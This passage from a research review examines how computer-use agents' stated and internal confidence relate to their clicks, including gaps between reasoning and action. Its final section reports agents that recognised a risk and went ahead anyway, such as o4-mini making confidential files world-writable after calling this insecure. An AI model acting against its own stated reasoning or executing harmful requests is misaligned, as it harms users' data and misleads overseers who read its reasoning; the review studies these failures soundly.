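Token probabilities can be just as inflated. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* reports that EvoCUA-8B's token probabilities averaged 0.833 on the same test, although only 35.2% of its clicks were right. The advantage of internal confidence in the open models is therefore that it ranks the clicks better.

### Closed models

Kumar and colleagues could compute eight scores for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since superseded. The best was always either a stated confidence score or a simple measure of agreement, the share of the five sampled clicks that landed within 50 pixels of the main click.

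| | Accuracy | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, best stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-V2** | 87.0% | 0.798 | 0.618 |
| **GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-Pro** | 36.7% | 0.735 | 0.711 |
| **GPT-5.4, OSWorld-G** | 66.7% | 0.619 | 0.770 |
| **GPT-5.4, UI-Vision** | 48.5% | 0.715 | 0.723 |
| **Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-V2** | 45.2% | 0.508 | 0.648 |
| **Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-Pro** | 34.1% | 0.731 | 0.695 |
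| **Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld-G** | 36.3% | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| **Sonnet 4.6, UI-Vision** | 36.9% | 0.651 | 0.520 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-V2** | 44.7% | 0.596 | 0.966 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-Pro** | 31.3% | 0.732 | 0.856 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, OSWorld-G** | 31.1% | 0.659 | 0.880 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro, UI-Vision** | 44.4% | 0.791 | 0.740 |

Stated confidence ranks first in six of the twelve tests. These tests lacked the hidden-state scores, the strongest alternatives, but that can't fully explain the result, because stated confidence ranks first in none of the 16 combinations when the open models are compared on the same eight scores.

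Stated confidence also seems more useful in some closed models. One-stage stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.539 on the two open specialists, 0.597 on the two general open models and 0.684 on the closed models. Among the closed models, Gemini scored 0.825, GPT-5.4 scored 0.673 and Sonnet scored 0.553, which is below the average for the general open models.

These results don't show that stated confidence is better than internal confidence in closed models. Stated confidence never scored above 0.770 for GPT-5.4 or Sonnet. A probe as good as those on the open models would beat that score in nearly every case, but only the companies that develop the closed models could train one.

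The test conditions also limit what the results for the closed models show. Kumar and colleagues allowed one response and no tools, and GPT-5.4 got 36.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. They cite 85.4% for the same model when it can crop and zoom repeatedly. An agent that can zoom would make fewer errors, and probably different ones, so its confidence might be more or less informative. Sonnet's 45.2% on ScreenSpot-V2 looks low, since all four open models got at least 87.8%. The researchers had to shrink large screenshots for Sonnet, and it sometimes gave pixel positions instead of the requested fractions of the screen. If they misread some of its clicks, Sonnet could have been rightly confident in a click that they marked wrong.

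### Why the rankings don't carry over

Kumar and colleagues found that a developer cannot reliably choose the best confidence score for a closed model by testing scores on an open one. They ranked the eight shared scores on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and on each closed model, dataset by dataset. The rank correlation averaged only 0.08, ranging from −0.76 to 0.88. Between open models on the same dataset, the same eight scores had an average correlation of 0.62, so the small number of scores does not explain the low correlation.

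The rankings on Qwen had an average correlation of 0.39 with those on Sonnet, −0.04 with those on GPT-5.4 and −0.11 with those on Gemini. The correlations were lowest for the two models with the most informative stated confidence. On Qwen, agreement among samples usually ranks near the top of the eight and stated confidence near the bottom, while on Gemini the order is often reversed. A change in the usefulness of stated confidence would produce this pattern, but three models are too few to establish the cause.

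Agreement can also fail to separate correct clicks from incorrect ones. On ScreenSpot-V2, Sonnet's agreement had an AUROC of 0.508, close to chance, as would happen if it repeated its incorrect clicks as consistently as its correct ones. Among open models, agreement on ScreenSpot-Pro had an AUROC of 0.823 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but 0.508 for the 72-billion-parameter version. A score therefore needs testing on the model that will use it, even within one family.

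### Gemini's near-perfect score

Gemini's AUROC of 0.966 on ScreenSpot-V2, where fewer than half of its clicks were right, is the highest in the benchmark. Kumar and colleagues checked whether it was an artefact by looking at the confidence scores of the 273 clicks, which fell into two groups. One group of 125 clicks had an average stated confidence of about 0.94, and 95.2% were right. The other 148 clicks had a stated confidence of 0, and 2.0% were right.

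These percentages correspond to 119 right clicks in the confident group and 3 in the other. Suppose we ignore the numbers and keep only the group each click belongs to, counting ties as half. AUROC is then

(119 × 145 + ½ × (119 × 6 + 3 × 145)) / (122 × 151) ≈ 0.968.

The two groups alone therefore account for the published figure. The result would be almost the same whether or not Gemini's confidence varied meaningfully among the clicks where it was fairly high.

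Kumar and colleagues conclude that Gemini's confidence is a credible signal here, but another part of their appendix suggests that formatting errors could explain the result. Gemini left out the one-stage confidence number on about half of its calls. On about 10% of the calls that contained a click, it also mixed two coordinate formats, and the researchers' program rejected the result. The zero-confidence group makes up 54% of the clicks, close to the share of calls without a number. If the analysis later treated missing numbers as zero confidence, this group would consist largely of responses that ignored the requested format, and many of those could also have had unusable clicks.

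This is a conjecture. The paper doesn't connect the two observations, and it says missing numbers were recorded as missing. The two-stage number, which comes from a separate turn, also reached 0.959, so a missing one-stage number can't explain everything unless the same faulty responses spoiled both. But the accuracy figures suggest faulty responses. Gemini was right about as often as the best open model in one group and almost never in the other, and differences in difficulty would not normally cause such a sharp split on an easy test.

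Recomputing AUROC on only the responses with a readable click and an explicit number would show whether Gemini's stated confidence detects wrong clicks or only bad formatting. For now, the figure shows that something in Gemini's output flagged nearly all of its failures on this test. A flag that only detected bad formatting could still be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't warn the biologist about a well-formed click on the wrong icon. The formatting problem may affect Gemini's other results too. Without Gemini, stated confidence beats internal confidence on three of eight tests.

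### Disagreement on individual clicks

Both studies compare each signal with correctness but not with the other signal, so they don't show how often a model states high confidence in a click while its internal confidence is low, or the reverse.

For UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-Pro, the best hidden-state score has an AUROC of 0.877 and the best stated number has an AUROC of 0.582. For these values to be 0.295 apart, the two signals must differ in how they rank at least 29.5% of the pairs of one correct and one incorrect click, counting a tie in only one signal as a difference.

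This minimum is zero when two signals have the same AUROC, but the signals can still disagree often. Here is an invented example with eight clicks.

| Click | Control | Outcome | Stated confidence | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Icon | Right | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Text label | Right | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | Text label | Right | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Text label | Right | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | Icon | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.1 |
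| 6 | Text label | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 7 | Icon | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | Icon | Wrong | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Each signal ranks 14 of the 16 right–wrong pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.875. But if a supervisor reviews every click below 0.5, whether clicks 1, 4, 5 and 8 get reviewed depends on which signal the supervisor uses. Those are half of the clicks, and they include three of the four icons and one of the four text labels. Click 5 is dangerous for someone who sees only the agent's words, because the agent sounds fairly sure and is wrong, while its internal confidence is very low.

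Kumar and colleagues describe a release of records that list each click with its outcome and scores. These would be enough to calculate the real rate, but a search found no public copy. The ScreenSpot datasets already label each target as text or an icon. *HyperClick* reports 718 text targets and 554 icons in ScreenSpot-V2, and 977 text targets and 604 icons in ScreenSpot-Pro.

The two signals use different scales, so a shared cutoff of 0.5 would be arbitrary. Researchers could instead have each signal flag its least confident 30% of clicks, breaking ties at random, and count the clicks that only one signal flags. They would do this separately for icons and text. If the signals flag shares p and q of the icons, unrelated signals would disagree on

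p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

of them. With p and q both at 0.3, that is 42%. A rate well below this would mean that the two signals tend to doubt the same icons, and a rate near it would mean that the agent's words say almost nothing about its internal confidence. With about 600 icons, the measured rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points.

Researchers would also need to compare icons and text among the wrong clicks alone. Otherwise, a higher disagreement rate for icons might reflect only the larger number of errors, because icons are much harder. Zhang and colleagues list Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on software development programs as 46.8% for text and 4.1% for icons.

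One result hints that different scores miss different clicks. Kumar and colleagues averaged pairs of scores, and the average beat the best single score in 19 of 64 trials on open models and 10 of 36 on closed ones. Some of these pairs combined stated confidence with token probabilities or agreement, but the published totals don't separate them from the other pairs.

Any rate from these records would apply to clicks that a model makes directly from an instruction and a screenshot. If an agent reasons first, its internal confidence might be higher and less informative, as it was in Welch and colleagues' tests with questions about images.

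## When the action departs from the reasoning

An agent can write a sincere hedge that doesn't affect its click. After the reasoning, the agent still has to choose a control and output that control's position, and either step can go wrong. Suppose the agent writes "I'm not sure what the gear icon does, so I'll use the overlapping squares" and then clicks the gear. It may have been more confident about the gear than its words suggest, or it may have chosen the squares and output the wrong position.

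### Knowing, choosing and pointing

A model can have the information it needs and still choose badly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9 × 9 text grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They describe three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. The separate question may have led the model to use a fact it wasn't using when it chose the move, so these cases don't show that it had recognized the wall when it made that choice.

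The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model pick a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a decision explicitly, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens before that statement. Hedges written between those two points didn't change the preferred move. The reasoning as a whole still affected the moves. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's moves followed the transplanted text.

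A model can choose the right target and still click in the wrong place. *One Forward Beats Two* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) measured which regions of a screenshot each layer of Qwen3-VL-4B responds to most strongly, given an instruction. Averaged over four benchmarks, the strongest region covered the target 69.0% of the time in the best middle layers, but 14.0% at the last layer. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the target was among the five strongest regions 93.5% of the time, but the model clicked correctly only 53.1% of the time.

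The 40-point gap overstates how often the model found the control and then missed it, because having the target among five candidates doesn't mean the model had singled it out. In a causal test, strengthening the model's attention to the target region raised accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, while doing the same for random parts of the image helped little or reduced accuracy. The information in the middle layers therefore does affect the click, and in some misses the model had located the control but clicked elsewhere, though the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

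Some slips depend on where the control is on the screen. *ScreenHaystack* (2026) found that every grounding model it tested, including versions of Qwen3-VL and UI-TARS, had "blind zones" where it clicked less accurately. These zones differ from model to model. If the biologist's toolbar falls in one, the agent may repeatedly miss the overlapping squares, however well it understands them.

### Execution gaps and reasoning gaps

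To separate errors in reasoning from errors in execution, researchers need to know which action the reasoning implied. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a second model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, to infer it. The model receives the agent's reasoning text c, the current screenshot and any history the agent had, and predicts the action most likely to follow, called the implied action f(c). The researchers compare both f(c) and the agent's real action a with a reference action a\*, which gives four possible outcomes.

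Suppose the overlapping squares do export the image, so the reference action is a click on them.

| Outcome | The agent writes | The agent clicks |
|---|---|---|
| **Both right** | "The overlapping squares export the image, so I'll click them." | The squares |
| **Execution gap** | "The overlapping squares export the image, so I'll click them." | The gear next to them |
| **Reasoning gap** | "The squares merge channels, so I'll open the File menu." | The squares |
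| **Both wrong** | "The gear opens the export settings, so I'll click it." | The gear |

Over N steps, the two gaps are the shares of steps with the corresponding outcome:

EG = (1/N) Σ 1[f(cₙ) = aₙ\* and aₙ ≠ aₙ\*]

RG = (1/N) Σ 1[f(cₙ) ≠ aₙ\* and aₙ = aₙ\*],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting RG from EG gives the accuracy of the reasoning minus the accuracy of the actions.

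In this scheme, a hedge changes the outcome only if it changes the planned action. "The squares probably export the image, so I'll click them" implies the same action with or without "probably", but "I'm not sure, so I'll hover over the icon first" changes the action from clicking to hovering.

Dong and colleagues tested six open agents on three sets of phone tasks. The table gives the execution gap followed by the reasoning gap, in percent.

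| EG / RG | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentCPM-GUI-8B** | 3.51 / 9.38 | 2.28 / 8.13 | 8.68 / 3.41 |
| **UI-TARS-7B-SFT** | 7.73 / 9.44 | 9.08 / 2.57 | 9.18 / 2.45 |
| **UI-TARS-7B-DPO** | 8.48 / 10.57 | 10.35 / 2.44 | 9.15 / 2.85 |
| **UI-TARS-1.5-7B** | 11.85 / 4.69 | 15.32 / 2.06 | 5.53 / 5.41 |
| **GUI-Owl-7B** | 10.29 / 5.12 | 21.75 / 2.88 | 12.31 / 4.74 |
| **GUI-Owl-32B** | 12.19 / 5.76 | 18.29 / 2.64 | 10.43 / 6.18 |

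The execution gap is the larger of the two in 14 of the 18 combinations, so the reasoning was usually more accurate than the actions. The biggest execution gaps are on CAGUI, a set of Chinese Android apps that were unfamiliar to every agent except AgentCPM. GUI-Owl-7B got 39% of its CAGUI steps wrong, and in more than half of those steps its reasoning implied the right action. Dong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty on unfamiliar screens is turning a correct plan into the right action.

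That is plausible, but the choice of AgentCPM as evaluator probably enlarges the gap. AgentCPM had trained on Chinese apps and got 91.21% of the CAGUI steps right as an agent, compared with 61.00% for GUI-Owl-7B. It also receives the screenshot, so it could turn a vague sentence like "I'll tap the button to continue" into the right tap, and the sentence would then count as correct reasoning. The rule-based consistency score in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* avoids this by giving vague reasoning a neutral mark. When people labelled a sample of GUI-Owl-7B's reasoning on CAGUI, the evaluator's judgments matched theirs 78.89% of the time. Agreement ranged from 77% to 94% across all the combinations checked, so differences of a few points between agents mean little.

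Larger models also have execution gaps. Dong and colleagues compared UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl and report that both gaps shrank with size, but that the largest models still had an execution gap above 10%. This conflicts with their detailed results, which put the execution gap at about 9.2% for the 7-billion-parameter versions on the same benchmark, lower than the figure for the largest models. A sizeable gap evidently remained at 72 billion parameters, but it is unclear how much the extra size helped.

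### Right actions with the wrong reasons

Dong and colleagues attribute reasoning gaps to shortcuts. During training, an agent sees many examples of a screen, an instruction and the right action. It may learn to choose the action directly from the screen and instruction, regardless of what its reasoning text says. An agent that has often seen overlapping squares used for exporting might click them even after writing that it will open the File menu. Any doubt it expressed about the squares would not have affected the click.

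AgentCPM's results fit this account. It was the most accurate agent on CAGUI, where its training data was most relevant, and also had the largest reasoning gap there. But the study didn't remove or alter the reasoning to see whether the action stayed the same, which would be a more direct test of a shortcut.

Some reasoning gaps also depend on how the study scores reasoning. In the paper's example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B is looking for podcasts in the New York Times app. It writes that it will click the back button in the top left corner, then presses the phone's own back button, which is the reference action. The study counts this as correct execution with wrong reasoning, although the two buttons would normally do the same thing.

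### How often words and actions disagree

Researchers can also measure a mismatch without deciding whether the reasoning was right. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent's reasoning to three other models, had each produce an action 32 times, and took the most common action from each. If the majority action across the three models differed from the agent's own action, they counted the step as inconsistent.

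In 2,493 of 10,000 steps by GUI-Owl-7B, the action differed from the one its reasoning implied. The action was right in 18.3% of these inconsistent steps, compared with 73.7% of the consistent ones, and about half of all wrong actions occurred in inconsistent steps. The 456 steps where the action was right but the reasoning implied a different one make up 4.6% of the total, which is close to the reasoning gaps of 2.9 to 5.1% that Dong and colleagues found for the same agent.

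The count of 2,493 inconsistent steps out of 10,000 may be too high. On 648 steps that people had sorted by hand, the judges were right 89.8% of the time. They seem to have recognised 95% of the inconsistent steps but only 84% of the consistent ones. If they made errors at the same rates on the 10,000 steps, the true share of inconsistent steps would be closer to 12% than 25%.

Qu and colleagues examined 108 of the mismatches. In 66 the agent performed the wrong type of action, in 40 it acted on the wrong target, and in two the action was invalid. Wrong types matter most for hedges. If an agent writes that it should check a tooltip but clicks instead, its error is in the type of action rather than the precision of its pointing.

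The reference action can also be at fault. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Help Mobile GUI Agent?* (March 2025), Zhang, Gao and Xu examined 67 AndroidControl steps where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's actions were marked right without reasoning and wrong with it. In about six, the reasoning was correct but the response didn't match it. In 32, the action marked wrong was an acceptable alternative that the benchmark didn't recognise. A measured execution gap can therefore include steps where the agent's action was acceptable.

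These studies used small open agents or an old Claude model. *AdaptArena* (2026) tests more recent models as web agents on tasks that depend on a user's preferences. Gemini-3-Pro completed only 47.37% of the tasks where it had inferred the preference correctly, and GPT-5.4 only 40.00%. Some clicks failed, but the agents also got stuck in loops and stopped at the wrong time, so the problem with execution is broader than slips.

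### When the screenshot and the text disagree

Agents that receive both a screenshot and a text description of the interface can make another kind of error. The two usually agree, but the text can be out of date or mislabelled. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, created such conflicts to find out which source a model follows. In one example, a highlighted control reads "Reservations" on the screen, but the researchers changed its text entry to "Budget Truck". They then asked the model which of the two labels the control had.

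They first gave each model the screenshot alone, to check that it could read the control. Their main measure covers only the controls that it read correctly:

perception–fusion gap = (controls read correctly from the screenshot, but answered from the text under conflict) / (controls read correctly from the screenshot).

On 120 pieces of web text, the gap ranged from 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 0.75 for InternVL3-8B. GPT-5.4, tested in June 2026, had a gap of 0.51. On a mixed set of 120 conflicts, two people who saw both the screenshot and the text followed the text only about 3% of the time.

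Three tests suggest that the models processed the image and that the copied words overrode it. When the researchers selected controls that a model could read from a tight crop, with the rest of the page removed, the gap barely changed. Where Qwen2.5-VL-7B had followed the text, blanking out the conflicting words in its input switched its answer back to match the screen in 63% of cases, compared with 3% when the same number of random text tokens were blanked. A third test estimated how much the image influenced the answer and found some influence in every case, about as much as when the model followed the screen. This is weaker evidence, since almost any input has some influence on a network's output.

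Real pages can cause the same error. On live websites, the researchers found clocks, tickers and counters that had changed between capturing the text and taking the screenshot. Four open models gave the outdated value for 38 to 88% of these, although the sample was only 42 items from 11 sites.

Models differ in what they take from the text. When the text and a phone screen conflicted about the type of a control, such as an icon or a switch, GPT-5.4 followed the screen 96% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano 42% of the time. OS-Atlas-7B, which was trained on text descriptions of interfaces, did so 40% of the time. An agent might therefore identify an icon from the screen but take a wrong name for it from the text, or the reverse.

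### From stated belief to click

A model's statements about the screen are related to its clicks. In a separate task, GPT-5.4 had to click controls under the same 120 conflicts, choosing from a list that contained the altered text. It clicked the wrong control in 65% of the cases where it had answered from the text, compared with 26% of those where it had answered from the screen. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the wrong click follows from the wrong belief.

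However, the remaining cases, 35% of the first group and 74% of the second, are all listed as "not-found", so neither group had any correct clicks. A correct belief seems to have kept the model from clicking the wrong control without enabling it to click the right one. In about 14 of 54 cases, GPT-5.4 had correctly stated what the screen showed and still clicked the wrong control. Someone comparing its words with its clicks might infer that it trusted the text despite what it said, but the altered list was its only way to select a control.

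The way an agent outputs its action has a large effect on which control it chooses. On the same phone screens, where the text of two controls had been swapped, Qwen2.5-VL-7B acted on the control named in the text in 11% of cases when it gave a click position, 64% when it gave an element's ID, 90% when it gave a number in a list and 98% when it gave a text label. But even without a conflict, the model made errors in 43% of cases with click positions, compared with 4% with list numbers, so click positions aren't a simple remedy.

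This may explain why two similar prompts had very different results. Telling GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was the authoritative source corrected 82% of the web-text answers in which it had followed the text, and its perception–fusion gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05. But four open models told to prioritize the screen when they acted still used the control named in the text 92 to 97% of the time, compared with 93 to 98% without the prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues explain that these agents had to act by giving a list number, which brought them back to the altered text regardless of the prompt.

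The comparison doesn't prove that a prompt can correct a model's beliefs but not its actions, because the answers came from GPT-5.4 and the actions came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-30B, InternVL3-8B and OS-Atlas-7B, on different tasks. GPT-5.4 may respond better to such instructions in general. Giving one model the same prompt for both the question and the click would settle this. The models also stated their confidence with each answer about the screen, but the published results don't include an analysis of it, so it is unknown whether their stated confidence was lower when the two sources disagreed.

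A better remedy was to check the chosen control before acting. The program cropped the image around it, asked the model whether the crop showed the target, and searched the other controls if it didn't. On simple web tasks, this cut the error rate under conflict from 96–100% to 56–75%, but required about two extra queries per action. Catching these errors early matters because when three of the open models followed the wrong text at the first step of a multi-step task, they failed at least 97% of the time, even though all the later screens were accurate.

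### Telling a slip from hidden confidence

A mismatch between a model's words and its click is weak evidence of hidden confidence, because the click may be a slip. In hidden confidence, the model's internal estimates favour the control it clicked, while its words express doubt about that control or favour another. In a slip, the estimates agree with the words, but the model clicks a different control. Treating every mismatch as hidden confidence would make hedges look less faithful than they are.

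Slips also make agents look overconfident. If the agent is 95% sure that the squares export the image and is right, but misses them by a few pixels, the click still counts as a confident error.

Researchers can start by checking which target the agent named in its reasoning. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how GUI agents fail, counts a grounding error only when the raw reasoning identifies the correct target and the action misses it or fails to activate it. This rule works only if the raw reasoning is available and identifies a specific control rather than just "the icon."

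The agent wrote about the squares but clicked the gear, so the next step is to keep its reasoning fixed and sample the click again, say 20 times. Qu and colleagues did this with three open models and found that, for most steps, all but a few of the sampled actions agreed. If 17 of the 20 clicks land on the squares and three on the gear, the original click was probably a slip caused by random sampling.

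If all 20 clicks land on the gear, the cause is more stable, but it could still be a slip. Researchers can test this by enlarging the toolbar or moving it to another part of the screen. If the clicks now reach the squares, the agent had trouble with the position, as it would in a blind zone. If the agent selects controls from a list, researchers should also check that the list matches the screen.

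If the clicks instead follow the gear wherever it moves, the model is choosing the gear despite its stated reasoning. To test whether it is confident about what the gear does, researchers can give it the screenshot without the old reasoning and ask ten times what the gear does. If it answers nine times that the gear exports the image, the model had confidence in the gear that its reasoning didn't express. If the answers vary widely, a learned shortcut is more likely, since the model clicks the gear consistently without a consistent view of its function. Researchers could test this further by replacing the reasoning with a plan to open the File menu, because an agent that follows a shortcut should still click the gear.

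Researchers need a different test when the agent takes the wrong type of action. If it writes "I should hover over the gear first" but then clicks the gear, they can tell it directly to "hover over the gear" on the same screen. An agent that clicks again may not know how to hover, or its list of actions may not include hovering. An agent that hovers reliably when told to, but repeatedly clicks after writing the same plan itself, can check the gear before clicking but doesn't.

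## Acting despite voiced doubt

An agent sometimes writes that it isn't sure what a control does and then clicks it on purpose. This can be the right choice even though it looks inconsistent, depending on how much harm a mistake would do and what other options the agent has.

### When a doubtful click is worth making

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, published in January 2026, uses the same scoring rule as Subramani and colleagues' test of tool calls. A right action gains 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and abstaining scores 0. For an agent with confidence c, acting scores c − (1 − c) × L points on average, so the agent should act when c is at least L / (1 + L).

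Suppose the biologist's agent is 60% confident that the overlapping squares export the image. If a mistake only creates a duplicate that the biologist can delete, L might be 0.2. The threshold is then 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%, so the agent should click, which gains 0.52 points on average. If a mistake overwrites the original image, L might be 4. The threshold is then 80%, so the agent should not click, because clicking loses 1 point on average. The agent could honestly write "this is probably the export icon" in both cases.

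The 60% also doesn't show how the agent divides the other 40%. If it gives 35% to "duplicate" and 5% to "overwrite", a click is worth 0.6 − 0.35 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.33 points. If it gives 20% to each, a click is worth −0.24 points. The agent should therefore click in the first case but not the second, even though its confidence in "export" is the same in both.

A computer-use agent can often hover over the icon before deciding. Suppose the tooltip always reveals what the icon does, and the time spent reading it lowers the score by k points. The agent then clicks only if the icon does export, so its expected score is c − k. Hovering beats an immediate click when k is less than (1 − c) × L. At 60% confidence and L = 0.2, that threshold is 0.08 points, so even a slightly slow check is worse than clicking immediately. At the same confidence and L = 4, leaving the icon alone is better than clicking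 immediately, and hovering beats leaving it alone when k is less than 0.6.

Sometimes an agent has no useful way to check a click it doubts. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision to intervene in an agent's run should depend on whether intervening now would change the outcome, not just on how likely the run is to fail. An agent that is likely to fail may still have no better option than to make the click.

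### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* uses a test called RiskEval to examine whether models become more cautious as the penalty for mistakes increases. The test covers ten models from 2025, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. Its questions come from GSM8K (school maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the hardest of the three.

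In the prompt, the researchers told the model the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged up to 100 points, and asked it either to answer and state its confidence or to abstain. They didn't tell it the confidence threshold above which it should answer, which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. They then used the threshold and the model's stated confidence to work out whether it should have answered each question. Policy consistency is the share of questions on which the model's actual decision matched this result.

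Stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But the models didn't abstain more often either. On HLE and GPQA, policy consistency was high for penalties up to 5 and dropped sharply from 10 upwards. A model that answers everything will agree with the rule whenever the threshold is low, so the high consistency at low penalties isn't evidence of good judgement.

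On HLE with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini had a mean stated confidence of 0.67 and a policy consistency of 0.256. Its average utility was −0.537, after dividing by 1 + L to put different penalties on the same scale. Utility improved to −0.087 when the researchers instead made each decision by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold.

Abstaining from every question would have scored 0, which is better than −0.087. All ten models would have scored better on HLE at these penalties by always abstaining. The rule helped mainly by making the models abstain more. Their stated confidence wasn't good enough to pick out the few answers worth giving.

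The paper's summary that models "almost never abstain" also seems too strong for GPT-5-mini. If a model answers every question, its scaled utility equals its accuracy minus the threshold, so GPT-5-mini would have needed an accuracy of at least 37% to score −0.537. Its accuracy averaged only 26.5%, even as the researchers progressively discarded its least confident answers. It must therefore have abstained on a fair number of questions, but without adjusting to the penalty.

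In a second version of the prompt, the researchers told the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, but this made almost no difference.

RiskEval tests question answering, and its penalties are only numbers in a prompt. A model might respond differently to a dialog box that warns of permanent deletion. The researchers also note that stated confidence is only a proxy for a model's true internal confidence, which may match its decisions better.

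### Internal confidence and the decision to abstain

There is some evidence that language models' confidence affects their behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions. In the first round, the models had to answer, and the researchers recorded the probability of each chosen answer and, in a separate turn, the model's stated confidence. In the second round, they added an option to abstain and told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

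The less confident a model had been in the first round, the more likely it was to abstain in the second. This effect was about ten times as large as those of the other factors the researchers tested, such as the question's topic. Stated confidence predicted abstention in all four models even after accounting for answer probability, although it was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence may therefore reflect doubt that affects a model's decision but doesn't show in the probability of its answer.

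The researchers also altered the hidden states of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They found a direction that separated 25 correct high-confidence answers from 25 correct low-confidence ones. Shifting the hidden states towards high confidence made the model abstain less, and shifting them the other way made it abstain more. The shifts were at most 6% of the hidden state's typical size.

However, Kumaran and colleagues chose the 50 examples by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The direction may therefore partly represent a preference for the "abstain" option, and shifting that preference would change the abstention rate regardless of the model's confidence in its answer. The link between first-round confidence and second-round abstention avoids this problem because the first round had no "abstain" option.

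These results are compatible with RiskEval's. In the final part of the experiment, the researchers gave the models an explicit confidence threshold and varied it, and the models used their confidence to apply it. RiskEval gave its models only the penalty, so they had to work out the threshold themselves. Perhaps models can act on their doubts but are bad at working out the right threshold from a penalty. The two studies also used different models and questions, so this explanation needs a direct test, such as telling the models in RiskEval to abstain when their confidence is below 91%.

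### Recognised risks on the desktop

The most relevant test on real interfaces is BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 desktop tasks that Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR in *Just Do It!?*. In a third of the tasks, the instruction looks harmless but the files or messages involved make it harmful. Another third have ambiguous instructions, and the rest contain contradictory or impossible requests. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. They call an intention to pursue a goal regardless of safety, feasibility or context "blind goal-directedness". A judge model decided whether each agent showed this intention and whether it carried it out.

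On average, agents showed the intention in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers dropped candidate tasks that didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also told the judge to flag doubtful cases. In 48 runs that humans also labelled, the judge's few errors about intention were all false alarms.

The ambiguous tasks are closest to the example of the biologist's icon. In one, the agent must run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guessed from the file names and ran one that deleted everything, when they could have read both scripts first. Across all the ambiguous tasks, agents averaged 74.0% for intention and 42.6% for carrying it out.

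Prompts reduced the problem without removing it. Asking agents to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the overall rate from 80.8% to 65.2%. Asking them also to reflect before each action lowered it to 61.4%. The effect of the reflection prompt varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 4's rate fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 84.4% to 88.8%.

Shayegani and colleagues describe two ways in which agents recognised a risk and went ahead. The first is thought–action disconnect, in which the action contradicts the reasoning. In one example, a user asked an o4-mini agent to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which lets anyone on the computer read and change them. The agent wrote that 777 was insecure and 700 was safer, added that the next step would be to run the command if the user still wanted 777, and then ran it.

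In the second, request-primacy, the agent reasons that it should act because the user asked it to. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to create a 20,000 GB swap partition on a 54 GB disk. It wrote that the request was "both unsafe and unrealistic" but that it should proceed as requested, and it began entering the size.

The setup may have contributed to both. The o4-mini agent's remark reads like an offer that the user could decline, but the agent had no way to wait for a reply. The standard prompt let agents return only code or one of three signals meaning wait, fail or done, and it discouraged them from choosing "fail". The prompt for OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview told the agent that it had full authority, that nobody would be watching and that it shouldn't ask for confirmation.

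The two patterns are qualitative findings, and the study gives no rate for either. It does give a combined count, for three models, of runs in which the agent recognised a harm or contradiction and still pursued the goal. The table compares these runs first with all runs the judge flagged, and then with all runs in which the agent recognised the problem. The second comparison uses the researchers' assumption that the agent recognised the problem in every safe run.

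| | Went ahead, out of all flagged runs | Went ahead, out of runs that recognised the problem |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 9 of 76 | 9 of 23 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 7 of 59 | 7 of 38 |
| **o4-mini** | 11 of 78 | 11 of 23 |

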